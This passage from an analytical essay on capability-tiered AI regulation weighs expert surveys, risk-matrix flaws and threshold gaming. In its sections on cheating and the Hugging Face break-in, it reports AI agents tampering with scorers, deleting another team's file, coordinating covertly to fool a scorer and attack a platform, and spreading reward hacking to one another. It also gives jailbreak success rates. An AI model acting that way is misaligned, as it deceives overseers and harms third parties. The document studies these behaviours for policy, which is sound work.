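The model in last place is the most relevant here because it would organise an institution by the rows of the matrix. Some participants expected its two divisions to argue over borderline systems, and one wrote that the distinction "will be irrelevant once AGI emerges". Yet 49% gave a 9 or 10 to clearly separating the rules for AGI from those for narrow AI. The panel therefore moderately supported Glenn's central premise in principle, but was lukewarm about building an organisation around it.

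### Surveys of specialists in 2023 and 2024

Two other surveys asked narrower groups of experts. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, listed 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI. They invited 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Each expert rated the practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

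The experts approved of nearly all the practices. Their average rating was 1.39, and they disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. They rated pre-deployment risk assessment and testing for dangerous capabilities highest, at 1.9 each, followed by outside audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), at 1.8. They gave the lowest ratings to notifying other AI companies (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting companies scrutinise one another (0.7). Only notifying other companies lacked majority support, with about 42% in favour.

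Half the respondents finished the survey in 11 minutes or less. Someone who rated all 50 practices in that time spent about 13 seconds on each, which is enough to give a general opinion but not to think through how a practice might fail. Company employees gave higher average ratings than academics (1.54 against 1.16), perhaps because Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what the companies already did. The researchers chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so specialists in the harms of narrow AI probably had little influence on the results.

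A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). This group was more varied and included specialists in infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. The experts judged whether each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for six of the eight measures the researchers recommended most strongly.

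| Measure | Agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

Support for filtering varied by 33 points depending on the risk, while support for whistleblower protection varied by only nine. This makes sense because a filter has to recognise a particular kind of harm, whereas an employee can report any kind. The variation suggests that a table of controls should have separate rows for different dangers, as Anthropic's current policy does.

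Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that too few of their experts worked in industry, only 7.9%, or about six people. Outside audits did well in both surveys, but the surveys are not fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler worked on both and the later list of measures drew partly on the earlier one. Uuk and two of the other researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had its own proposals for regulating AI. The institute also helped pay for the first phase of Glenn's study.

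### Approval and effectiveness

An expert can approve of a measure without knowing whether it works. The 2024 survey partly avoided this problem by asking about effectiveness and having experts choose their preferred combinations. But it assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. The audit result therefore shows that most experts think good audits would help. It doesn't show whether real audits are good, which is probably a harder question.

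At least 91% of the 2024 panel considered every measure technically feasible, including "unlearning", which is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on managing AI risks, reports that unlearning suppresses such abilities in most situations, but that determined users can easily bring them back with the right prompts or further training. Unlearning is therefore feasible but not a dependable control for a model whose weights anyone can download.

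Removing dangerous material from the training data has also had uneven results. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that it can keep a model from learning a complex scientific field but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A regulator might reasonably require this filtering to reduce the risk of biological weapons and choose a different control for harassment.

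The surveys did not cover some effects of these controls. None of the 2023 respondents opposed tests for dangerous capabilities, yet AISI's agents later acted against real people and organisations during such a test. Risk assessment before deployment was among the highest-rated measures in both surveys, but an assessment made just before release can come too late. OpenAI was already concerned about Astra in August 2026, while the model was still in development. The evidence on outside scrutiny is more encouraging. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked, although this doesn't show that the review prevented any harm.

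### The same control at two levels

To support a matrix, experts would have to do more than approve of a control. They would have to say that it suits one level better than another. Let *V* be the value of a control at a given level, meaning the harm it prevents minus what it costs, including lost benefits. Putting audits in the bottom row and a ban in the top row implies two claims:

V(audit, narrow) > V(ban, narrow)

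V(audit, superintelligent) < V(ban, superintelligent).

Costs have to be part of the comparison, since a ban that everyone obeys would prevent more harm than an audit at any level.

None of the three surveys tested both claims. The Millennium Project's panel rated rules for AGI, the 2023 survey covered companies building AGI, and the 2024 survey covered general-purpose models. Combining their results doesn't help, because the surveys had different respondents, questions and scales, so a score of 9 out of 10 in one is not equivalent to "agree" in another.

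A better survey would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could describe a tumour detector, an AI agent and a superintelligence, and ask the same experts to rate the same dozen controls for each, taking costs into account. If the controls ranked in the same order for all three systems, one list would be enough for every level. If the order changed, the ratings would support the structure of the matrix, though the experts could still be wrong.

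The best existing support for separating narrow from general systems comes from comparing procedures, which readers can check without relying on a panel's ratings. Ziosi and colleagues found that most risk-management standards for AI date from before general-purpose models and mainly address narrow systems. Safety standards normally start with a product's intended use. That use is easy to state for a tumour detector but not for a general model, and this difference is a concrete reason to use different controls.

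### Which risks existing rules cover

Another kind of evidence is what governments and companies have chosen to put in their rules. The 2026 count that gave Anthropic's policy higher marks than the EU's AI Act on control and security covered 21 laws, declarations and company policies. Its author chose them for prominence, geographic variety and relevance to the most advanced AI, and scored each on 29 kinds of risk:

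- 0 if the text doesn't mention the risk;
- 1 if it only mentions it;
- 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommendations;
- 3 if it also provides for enforcement.

The average over all 609 scores was 0.64. Grouping the risks into eight categories gives 21 × 8 = 168 cells. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Coverage was best for alignment and control, with an average of 1.04, and worst for economic risks, at 0.30.

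The author concludes that the gap is enormous, but a low average is partly a result of the method. A treaty that scored 3 on one category and 0 on the other seven would average 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.4, even if it was never meant to cover those seven. A treaty on biological weapons, for example, isn't meant to address unemployment. The highest score for each risk among the texts binding in a given country would be a better guide to whether people there are protected.

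The author acknowledges that the scale can't distinguish a well-drafted rule from a poorly drafted one with the same score, and that a score of 3 doesn't mean a policy is effective. The count is most useful for its explanation that rules tend to cover risks that can be addressed with existing tools, such as safety tests and published reports, and to neglect those that would need new institutions. If that is right, controls are common in existing rules partly because they were easy to adopt.

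### How engineering standards improved

A defender of the matrix could reply that engineering standards often begin as expert judgement too. In the 1920s, for example, American rules for pressure vessels required the metal to be about five times as strong as the expected load demanded. Engineers later lowered the factor to four and, in 1999, to 3.5, as materials and inspections improved and they gained experience. The original experts had been too cautious, but their rule was still far better than having no rule.

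Experts can also be too confident. Before 1994, structural engineers considered steel frames with welded joints among the safest designs for earthquakes, because they expected the steel to bend without breaking. After the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles that year, inspectors found cracked joints in more than a hundred such buildings. None had collapsed, so engineers could learn from the damage before a collapse killed anyone inside. Researchers tested new designs, and the building codes changed.

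The reply is strong for narrow systems, which produce plenty of data. If a rule for tumour detectors is too weak, hospitals can count the missed tumours and regulators can tighten the rule. The reply is reasonably strong for general systems, as the research on unlearning shows, but some of their harms appear slowly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers mostly test safeguards on short conversations, while some damage to users builds up over months.

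Nobody can observe the outcomes of superintelligence yet, and the first serious failure might leave no chance to revise the standard. The case for a ban in the top row therefore depends on an argument about irreversible mistakes. That argument may well be right, but a larger panel of experts would strengthen it very little.

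## Whether risk rises with capability level

The argument for the top row's ban assumes that a superintelligence would be more dangerous than the systems below it. The lower rows depend on a milder version of the same assumption, since the controls get stricter as capability increases.

The basic case that risk rises with capability is strong. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital gets more help from a model that can break into a well-defended network than from one that can't. An agent that pursues the wrong goal also does more damage if it is good at pursuing goals. The UK's cyber results fit this pattern, since both Astra models beat the hardest range and GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, never did.

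In Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime, greater capability makes attacks more likely to succeed and more damaging, so risk rises if nothing else changes. But the systems in a matrix can also differ in how often criminals use them. Suppose criminals use a strong model for 10 attacks a year, half of which succeed, and a weaker model for 1,000 attacks, 5% of which succeed. The strong model contributes to 5 successful attacks and the weaker one to 50. If each successful attack does the same damage, a matrix that assigns controls by capability puts the stricter controls on the less harmful model.

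### Dangerous narrow systems

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a program for finding new medicines could also propose poisons. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The program couldn't hold a conversation or plan anything, so it would fall in the lowest capability row of almost any matrix.

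The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and some of the predictions may have been wrong. A criminal would also need materials, equipment and training to turn a design into a weapon. The study is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can do one difficult step, but not that it can replace a chemist.

Biological design tools, which predict how proteins, genes or viruses behave or propose new ones, raise a similar concern. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of them for potential misuse and put 13 in the most worrying category. Most of the 13 were free for anyone to download. The same year, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A software update caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Order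 screening does not fit the matrix, because a supplier can check an order without knowing which AI system, if any, produced the design.

A defender of the matrix can reply that a narrow tool mainly helps people who already know how to use it, while a general model can explain the tool to a beginner and an agent may be able to run it unaided. General systems therefore let many more people use the tool to cause harm, which is a good reason to control them strictly. But a skilled chemist can use the tool without a general model's help, so the tool still needs controls of its own. Toh and Jain's rule of taking the highest score would provide these controls, unlike a rule based only on generality.

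### Uneven capability

One system can be above expert level at some tasks and below ordinary people at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each variant four times.

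GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its strict score is higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% on a single try but only 73.7% on the strict score, which put it ninth.

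The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Volunteers or paid raters working without tools would also be expected to make some mistakes, and the human testers answered 90.8% of the sampled questions correctly, below the best models' single-try score on the full set. People and models make different kinds of mistakes. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on types such as logical deduction, which models almost always solve, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were hard for models.

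*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past jobs, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. On the easy questions, however, GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth and Fable ninth. Which model belongs in a higher row of the matrix therefore depends on whether the tester gives more weight to freelance projects or to easy questions.

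A score of 41.3% is also hard to assign to a capability level. A system that fails most of the projects doesn't match skilled humans across all the work tested, but it does professional work on about two projects in five. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to the client, so the figure doesn't cover all jobs.

How unevenness affects risk depends partly on who uses the system. An attacker can usually try again and needs only one success, whereas a hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions needs every answer to be right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last in the exam, answered 83.6% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% correctly all four times. The first kind of figure matters more for misuse, and the second for accidents. As models become more reliable, accidents in a given job should become rarer, which is the opposite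 of what the matrix assumes. People may offset some of this gain by trusting better models with more important jobs.

The best reply is that different abilities still tend to improve together. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about the same period that models went from completing none of the UK's company-network ranges to completing the hardest one. A government can therefore use a rough general level as a warning that dangerous skills are on the way, even if it can't tell which will arrive first. The unevenness may last, though. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, argue that training mostly strengthens the skills its goal rewards, so bigger models trained for the same narrow goal would stay uneven. Their mainly theoretical account is only modest evidence about real models.

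### Propensity to cheat

A capable system does little harm through misalignment if it almost never tries to do anything forbidden. The security company Gray Swan measures this propensity in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

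Seven of the models also took the exam of easy questions, which gives a rough comparison between cheating and one kind of capability.

| Model | Strict score on easy questions | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
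| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

In this small group, the models that did better on the exam mostly cheated less. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the middle rows means little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance. A matrix based on capability alone would put its strictest controls on the model that cheated least.

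Risk may have no clear relationship with capability. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models didn't consistently try to cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large effect.

AISI also gives the strongest defense of the matrix. Even if the rate of cheating stays the same, a more capable model may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. In the Gray Swan figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra (62.8 ÷ 0.8), so the two would be equally risky per task if Astra's average cheat did 78 times as much damage. That is quite possible if Flash deletes a file and Astra breaks into a company's network.

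A low score on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this earlier Astra model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, so in this case the more capable model was also more prone to misbehave. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had turned off the classifiers that would normally block them.

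In misuse, the harmful intent comes from the user, and the relevant property of the model is how often it refuses. Gray Swan's testers got past the safeguards against biological weapons in 2.9% of single attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. Thirteen extra tries won't deter a determined attacker, unless the developer notices the failed ones and closes the account. For misuse, what a model can do once its safeguards fail probably matters more than the difference between the two rates.

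### The Hugging Face break-in

All these figures describe single agents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known software flaws. The agents came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the system this way.

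Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that mark tasks as solved. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that its members couldn't have reached alone.

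About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around, so any one of them could have cheated successfully with the code it already had. The group did serious harm partly because it wrongly believed the check existed, a basic mistake that a ranking by capability would not predict.

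It is hard to say which row of the matrix 1,200 agents belong in. Testing one agent gives only that agent's level, and most definitions cover only single agents. The usual definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best humans "singly or together", but it doesn't specify whether many copies of an AI count as one system. Among published triggers, the Future of Life Institute's limit on operations per second while a system is running comes closest to an answer, because 1,200 agents need roughly 1,200 times as much computation as one. However, the limit accounts for this only if the regulator adds the copies' computation together.

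Numbers alone can turn a small risk into a large one. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to contact the others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

Once one agent has found the channel and left a message there, the others can find it much more easily. A safety assessment that correctly put the risk for one agent at 0.1% would therefore be very misleading about the whole experiment.

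Contact with other agents can also change how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% did. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

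The size of a group mattered much less than what its members saw. In teams of 256 with no example of cheating to copy, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. In networks of the same size where Vaid had planted one cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in other settings.

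Capability still limits what a group can do. A thousand copies of a chess program would not have attacked anyone, and better agents presumably make better groups. So the matrix could still work despite this difficulty if testers assigned a level to each deployment, meaning the model together with its tools, the number of copies and how they can communicate. A developer would then have to repeat the tests before going from ten agents to a thousand, even if the model hadn't changed.

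### Bias, surveillance and lost work

Bias and other social harms depend mostly on how people use a system and how many people it affects, though matrices often put these harms in the row for narrow systems. Suppose employers use a narrow hiring program on 100,000 applicants and it unfairly rejects 4% of them, or 4,000 people. If employers use a better general model on 10 million applicants and it unfairly rejects only 1%, it harms 100,000 people, 25 times as many.

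Surveillance can spread as AI becomes more capable. A face-recognition program can pick a person out of a crowd, but somebody has to decide whom to look for and what the sightings mean. A general model could read that person's messages, combine them with the sightings and write a report, which would make it much cheaper to watch a whole population. The face-recognition program remains harmful after general models become available.

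Professionals can also lose income to AI before AGI exists. Claude Fable 5.2 fails at about 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but if a client tried it first on every project, professionals would still lose the other 41%.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) expect many such effects, including surveillance and job automation, to become more disruptive as capabilities grow. This partly supports the assumption that risk rises with capability level. It also undermines giving social harms and catastrophic risks separate rows, because the same general system can cause both. Stix and Maas add that near-term problems can leave a society more vulnerable to later ones. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust what they see and hear might find it harder to agree on a response to a dangerous system.

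They therefore want people who worry about present harms and people who worry about advanced AI to work on shared policies. Their model is the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It is meant for urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute can't be settled soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An audit law could similarly win support from people who want auditors to look for bias and people who want them to look for dangerous skills.

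Stix and Maas support this with historical examples. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s may have weakened their influence on policy, whereas scientists who mostly agreed on their goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A few selected cases can't show that unity usually works, and the missile scientists may have succeeded for other reasons. The proposal is most convincing for measures that serve both groups at little extra cost, such as incident reports. It helps less when a regulator can afford only one team of testers, or when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Restricting access to the strongest models, for example, concentrates power.

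Under a joint agenda, a matrix would include checks for bias, privacy and effects on workers for any system used on people, whatever its capability level. An employer that replaced a narrow hiring program with a general model would have to test the new model for bias too.

### The worst a system can do

The assumption that risk rises with capability is partly right, because a system's ability at a particular dangerous task sets a rough upper limit on the harm it can do that way, and the limit rises with that ability. A system's overall level is a poorer guide, because a drug-discovery program can be capable of great harm through poisons and almost none in any other way. Actual risk can also be far below the limit if the system rarely misbehaves, runs in few copies and is used only by careful people.

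Theft removes most of those protections. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, run as many copies as they can afford and use them for anything. The model keeps its capabilities, so it makes sense to base the protection of its weights on how dangerous those capabilities are, as Google DeepMind does, even if the model hardly ever cheats.

The assumption that risk rises with capability is strongest for superintelligence. If one successful act could permanently disempower humanity, even a very low rate of misbehaviour would be too high. A misbehaviour rate of 0.8% per task is excellent for an agent that tidies files, but a superintelligence with the same rate would have about a 55% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 independent tasks.

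## What is lost when capability is cut into levels

A matrix divides a continuous range of ability into a few levels and treats everything within a level alike. Safety engineers know the effects well because many use a similar table, called a risk matrix. It sorts each hazard into bands for frequency and severity, then rates the combination low, medium or high. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice already lets AI developers describe a risk in this format, for example as unlikely but high in impact, without giving numbers.

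The bands are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no measured distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity and traffic-light colours, and adds that people favour them when they have little or no data. Anyone who regulates advanced AI also has little or no data.

### A table that reverses the order

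*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It gives many pairs the same rating even though one hazard is far worse than the other.

A table can also do worse than a coin toss. This can happen when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, which is normal, because people work hardest to prevent the severe ones. Suppose that expected loss is frequency times severity, and that

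severity = 0.75 − frequency.

The table splits both scales at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both numbers are below 0.5, and medium if one is above.

| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The low rating covers frequencies from 0.25 to 0.5. The expected loss is at least 0.125 for every low risk and at most 0.125 for every medium risk, so an official who deals with the medium risks first gets the order wrong every time.

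No choice of cut-offs completely solves the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight. Cox therefore asked only that every risk with the highest rating be greater than every risk with the lowest, that a rising risk pass through a middle rating between the two, and that equal risks be coloured consistently at the two extremes. For a table with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring meets these conditions. The cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, the lowest-likelihood row and lowest-severity column are green, and the other three cells are yellow.

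That result is a problem for AI, because the worst outcomes may be unlikely but extremely severe. If the bands split each scale into thirds, a hazard with a probability of 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1 is rated green, with an expected loss of 0.3. A hazard that scores 0.35 on both scales is rated yellow, with an expected loss of about 0.12.

In practice the damage may be smaller. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on twelve hazards of blood transfusion, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition for the objection to apply, yet the matrix put the larger risks in the higher category. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only when they added invented hazards that fitted the same pattern. The low category still covered risks that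 differed a thousandfold. They advise organisations to keep using matrices to start discussions, but not to make decisions.

A level-by-response matrix is cruder than the tables Cox criticised because its rows usually leave out frequency. If capability stands in for severity, the matrix would rank the first hazard in the table above highest, although it has the smallest expected loss of the five. The ranking is reliable when frequency and severity rise together, but it can fail when more capable models misbehave less often, as they mostly did in Gray Swan's tests of cheating.

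Another weakness is that the top row has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) gives an example from the oil industry, where a matrix rates every loss above $20 million "catastrophic", so a $50 billion blowout gets the same rating as a $20 million accident. A row for superintelligence would likewise include both a system slightly better than the best humans and one vastly better, though a control that contained the first might be useless against the second.

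Numbered levels can also mislead readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always communicate risks better than a paragraph of text. In the British government's register of national risks, each step in likelihood is five times the one before, but labels of 1 to 5 make the steps look equal. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, people using the ordinary design got 7 of 18 comparisons right, and those using a redesigned one got 11. Tier numbers in AI schemes can lead to the same mistake, because the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 may be far larger than the step from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

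### Errors near a cut-off

Suppose that a strict rule applies to any system that scores 80 or more on a test of dangerous ability. A system's true score is 79, but the test has a standard error of 5, meaning that its results typically miss the true score by about five points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the system lands in the higher level is

P(Z ≥ (80 − 79) ÷ 5) = P(Z ≥ 0.2) ≈ 0.42.

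Here *Z* is a standard normal variable. The error is rarer for systems whose true scores are further from the line. A system with a true score of 75 is placed in the higher level about 16% of the time, and one with a true score of 70 about 2% of the time.

Adding tasks to a test improves its precision slowly, because halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent tasks. To bring the 42% down to 5%, testers would need a standard error of about 0.6, which would take nearly 70 times as many tasks. Few of the expensive simulations that test for dangerous abilities could grow that much.

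Repeated testing makes it easier for a developer to avoid the rule. A system with a true score of 81 belongs above the line but has a 42% chance of scoring below it. A developer who ran three independent tests and reported only the lowest result would have about an 81% chance of avoiding the rule. Rules therefore have to fix the number of attempts in advance, as Anterola and colleagues do in their rule based on a lower confidence bound.

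A regulator can also add a safety margin by starting the strict controls at a measured score of 70. A system with a true score of 80 would then avoid those controls only about 2% of the time, but half of all systems with a true score of 70 would face controls meant for more dangerous ones. The margin is worthwhile when missing a danger does far more harm than taking a needless precaution. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

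More accurate tests would still leave a sudden jump in the rules. Systems that score 79 and 81 are almost equally dangerous but face different duties, while systems that score 20 and 79 face the same ones. A regulator could soften the jump by making some duties increase gradually with a system's score, such as the number of test hours or the share of activity a company must monitor, but a treaty or a licence is harder to introduce gradually.

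### Stopping just below a line

A sharp line between capability levels gives companies a reason to stay under it. Suppose each point of capability is worth $1 million to a developer, and crossing the line at 80 costs $10 million in audits and security. A model that scores 85 then earns the developer less than one that scores 79. Crossing the line is worth it only if the model scores at least 90.

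Economists have found this behaviour in other fields. In France, many duties to workers begin when a company has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported in 2016 that French companies cluster at 49 employees and that far fewer have 50. Some may have under-reported their size, but others evidently chose not to grow.

The clearest case in AI is the US restriction, introduced in October 2022, on selling China chips that combined high computing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which kept the computing power of its A100 but had connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. A year later the US government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

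No developer seems to have said publicly that it kept a model just below a legal limit on training compute. That is weak evidence that no developer has kept one there, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may also exploit the definitions, for example by presenting a general system as a product for one low-risk industry.

If the score measured danger accurately, a developer who stopped at 79 would be doing what the rule intended. The harm comes when a company can lower the score without lowering the danger, as Nvidia partly did by slowing the connections and leaving the computing power intact. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a stand-in for what it is meant to control and the stand-in doesn't work.

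### Levels of automation

Engineers used numbered levels for machines long before anyone proposed levels of AGI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues later split the scale by type of task, because a machine can gather information automatically and still leave every decision to a person, and that difference is lost in a single number.

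The best-known scale is SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within defined conditions, such as one city in good weather, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

A higher level on this scale isn't necessarily more dangerous. Level 3 may be more dangerous than Level 2 or Level 4, because it relies on a person who has stopped paying attention to react quickly. Ford and Volvo said in the 2010s that they planned to skip Level 3 for roughly this reason. A car's level also depends on where it is, since a Level 4 taxi that leaves its approved area can no longer drive itself as designed.

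California built rules on these levels. A company that tests cars at Level 3 or above needs a state permit and must report how often a person takes over. Tesla told the state in 2020 that its city-driving software was Level 2, because the driver had to supervise it, so those duties did not apply. The description fitted the definitions, but it meant the state received no such reports on software steering customers' cars through city traffic.

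The strongest criticism came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 2012 it reviewed Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they were of little help to designers. The levels directed attention to the computer, although success depended on how the computer and its operator worked together. They also implied that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission, but a drone might fly itself to an area and then need close supervision over a target. The task force recommended dropping the levels and deciding explicitly which tasks go to the person and which to the machine at each stage.

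Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to loss of control over AI. They base their controls on where people use a system, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that only needs to read a database, for example, should not be able to delete it. A company can apply this rule without knowing whether the agent is an AGI. Yet Stix and colleagues use levels to describe the harm. They rated twelve scenarios from 0 to 100 for severity and persistence, and divided them into three degrees whose boundaries they say are not exact.

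The task force was advising designers, who can make a new decision for each mission, so its criticism applies less strongly to law. California has to tell hundreds of companies in advance who needs a permit, and Level 3 has been a workable threshold for that despite its flaws.

### Why law still needs lines

Many laws set a threshold on a continuous quantity. A driver just under the blood alcohol limit is hardly safer than one just over it, but a numerical limit lets drivers know what the law forbids and lets police enforce it consistently. The alternative is a principle, such as "do not drive dangerously". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines the same choice for nine AI safety practices, including evaluations and the protection of model weights.

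Companies also need to know the rules in advance. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A developer then can't tell whether to add a safeguard, delay a release or start again. Even a badly placed line would let developers plan and let a court check whether officials had treated two companies alike. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a useful standard for such a line by requiring that different evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict.

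According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, most governments and companies in the debate accept that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category.

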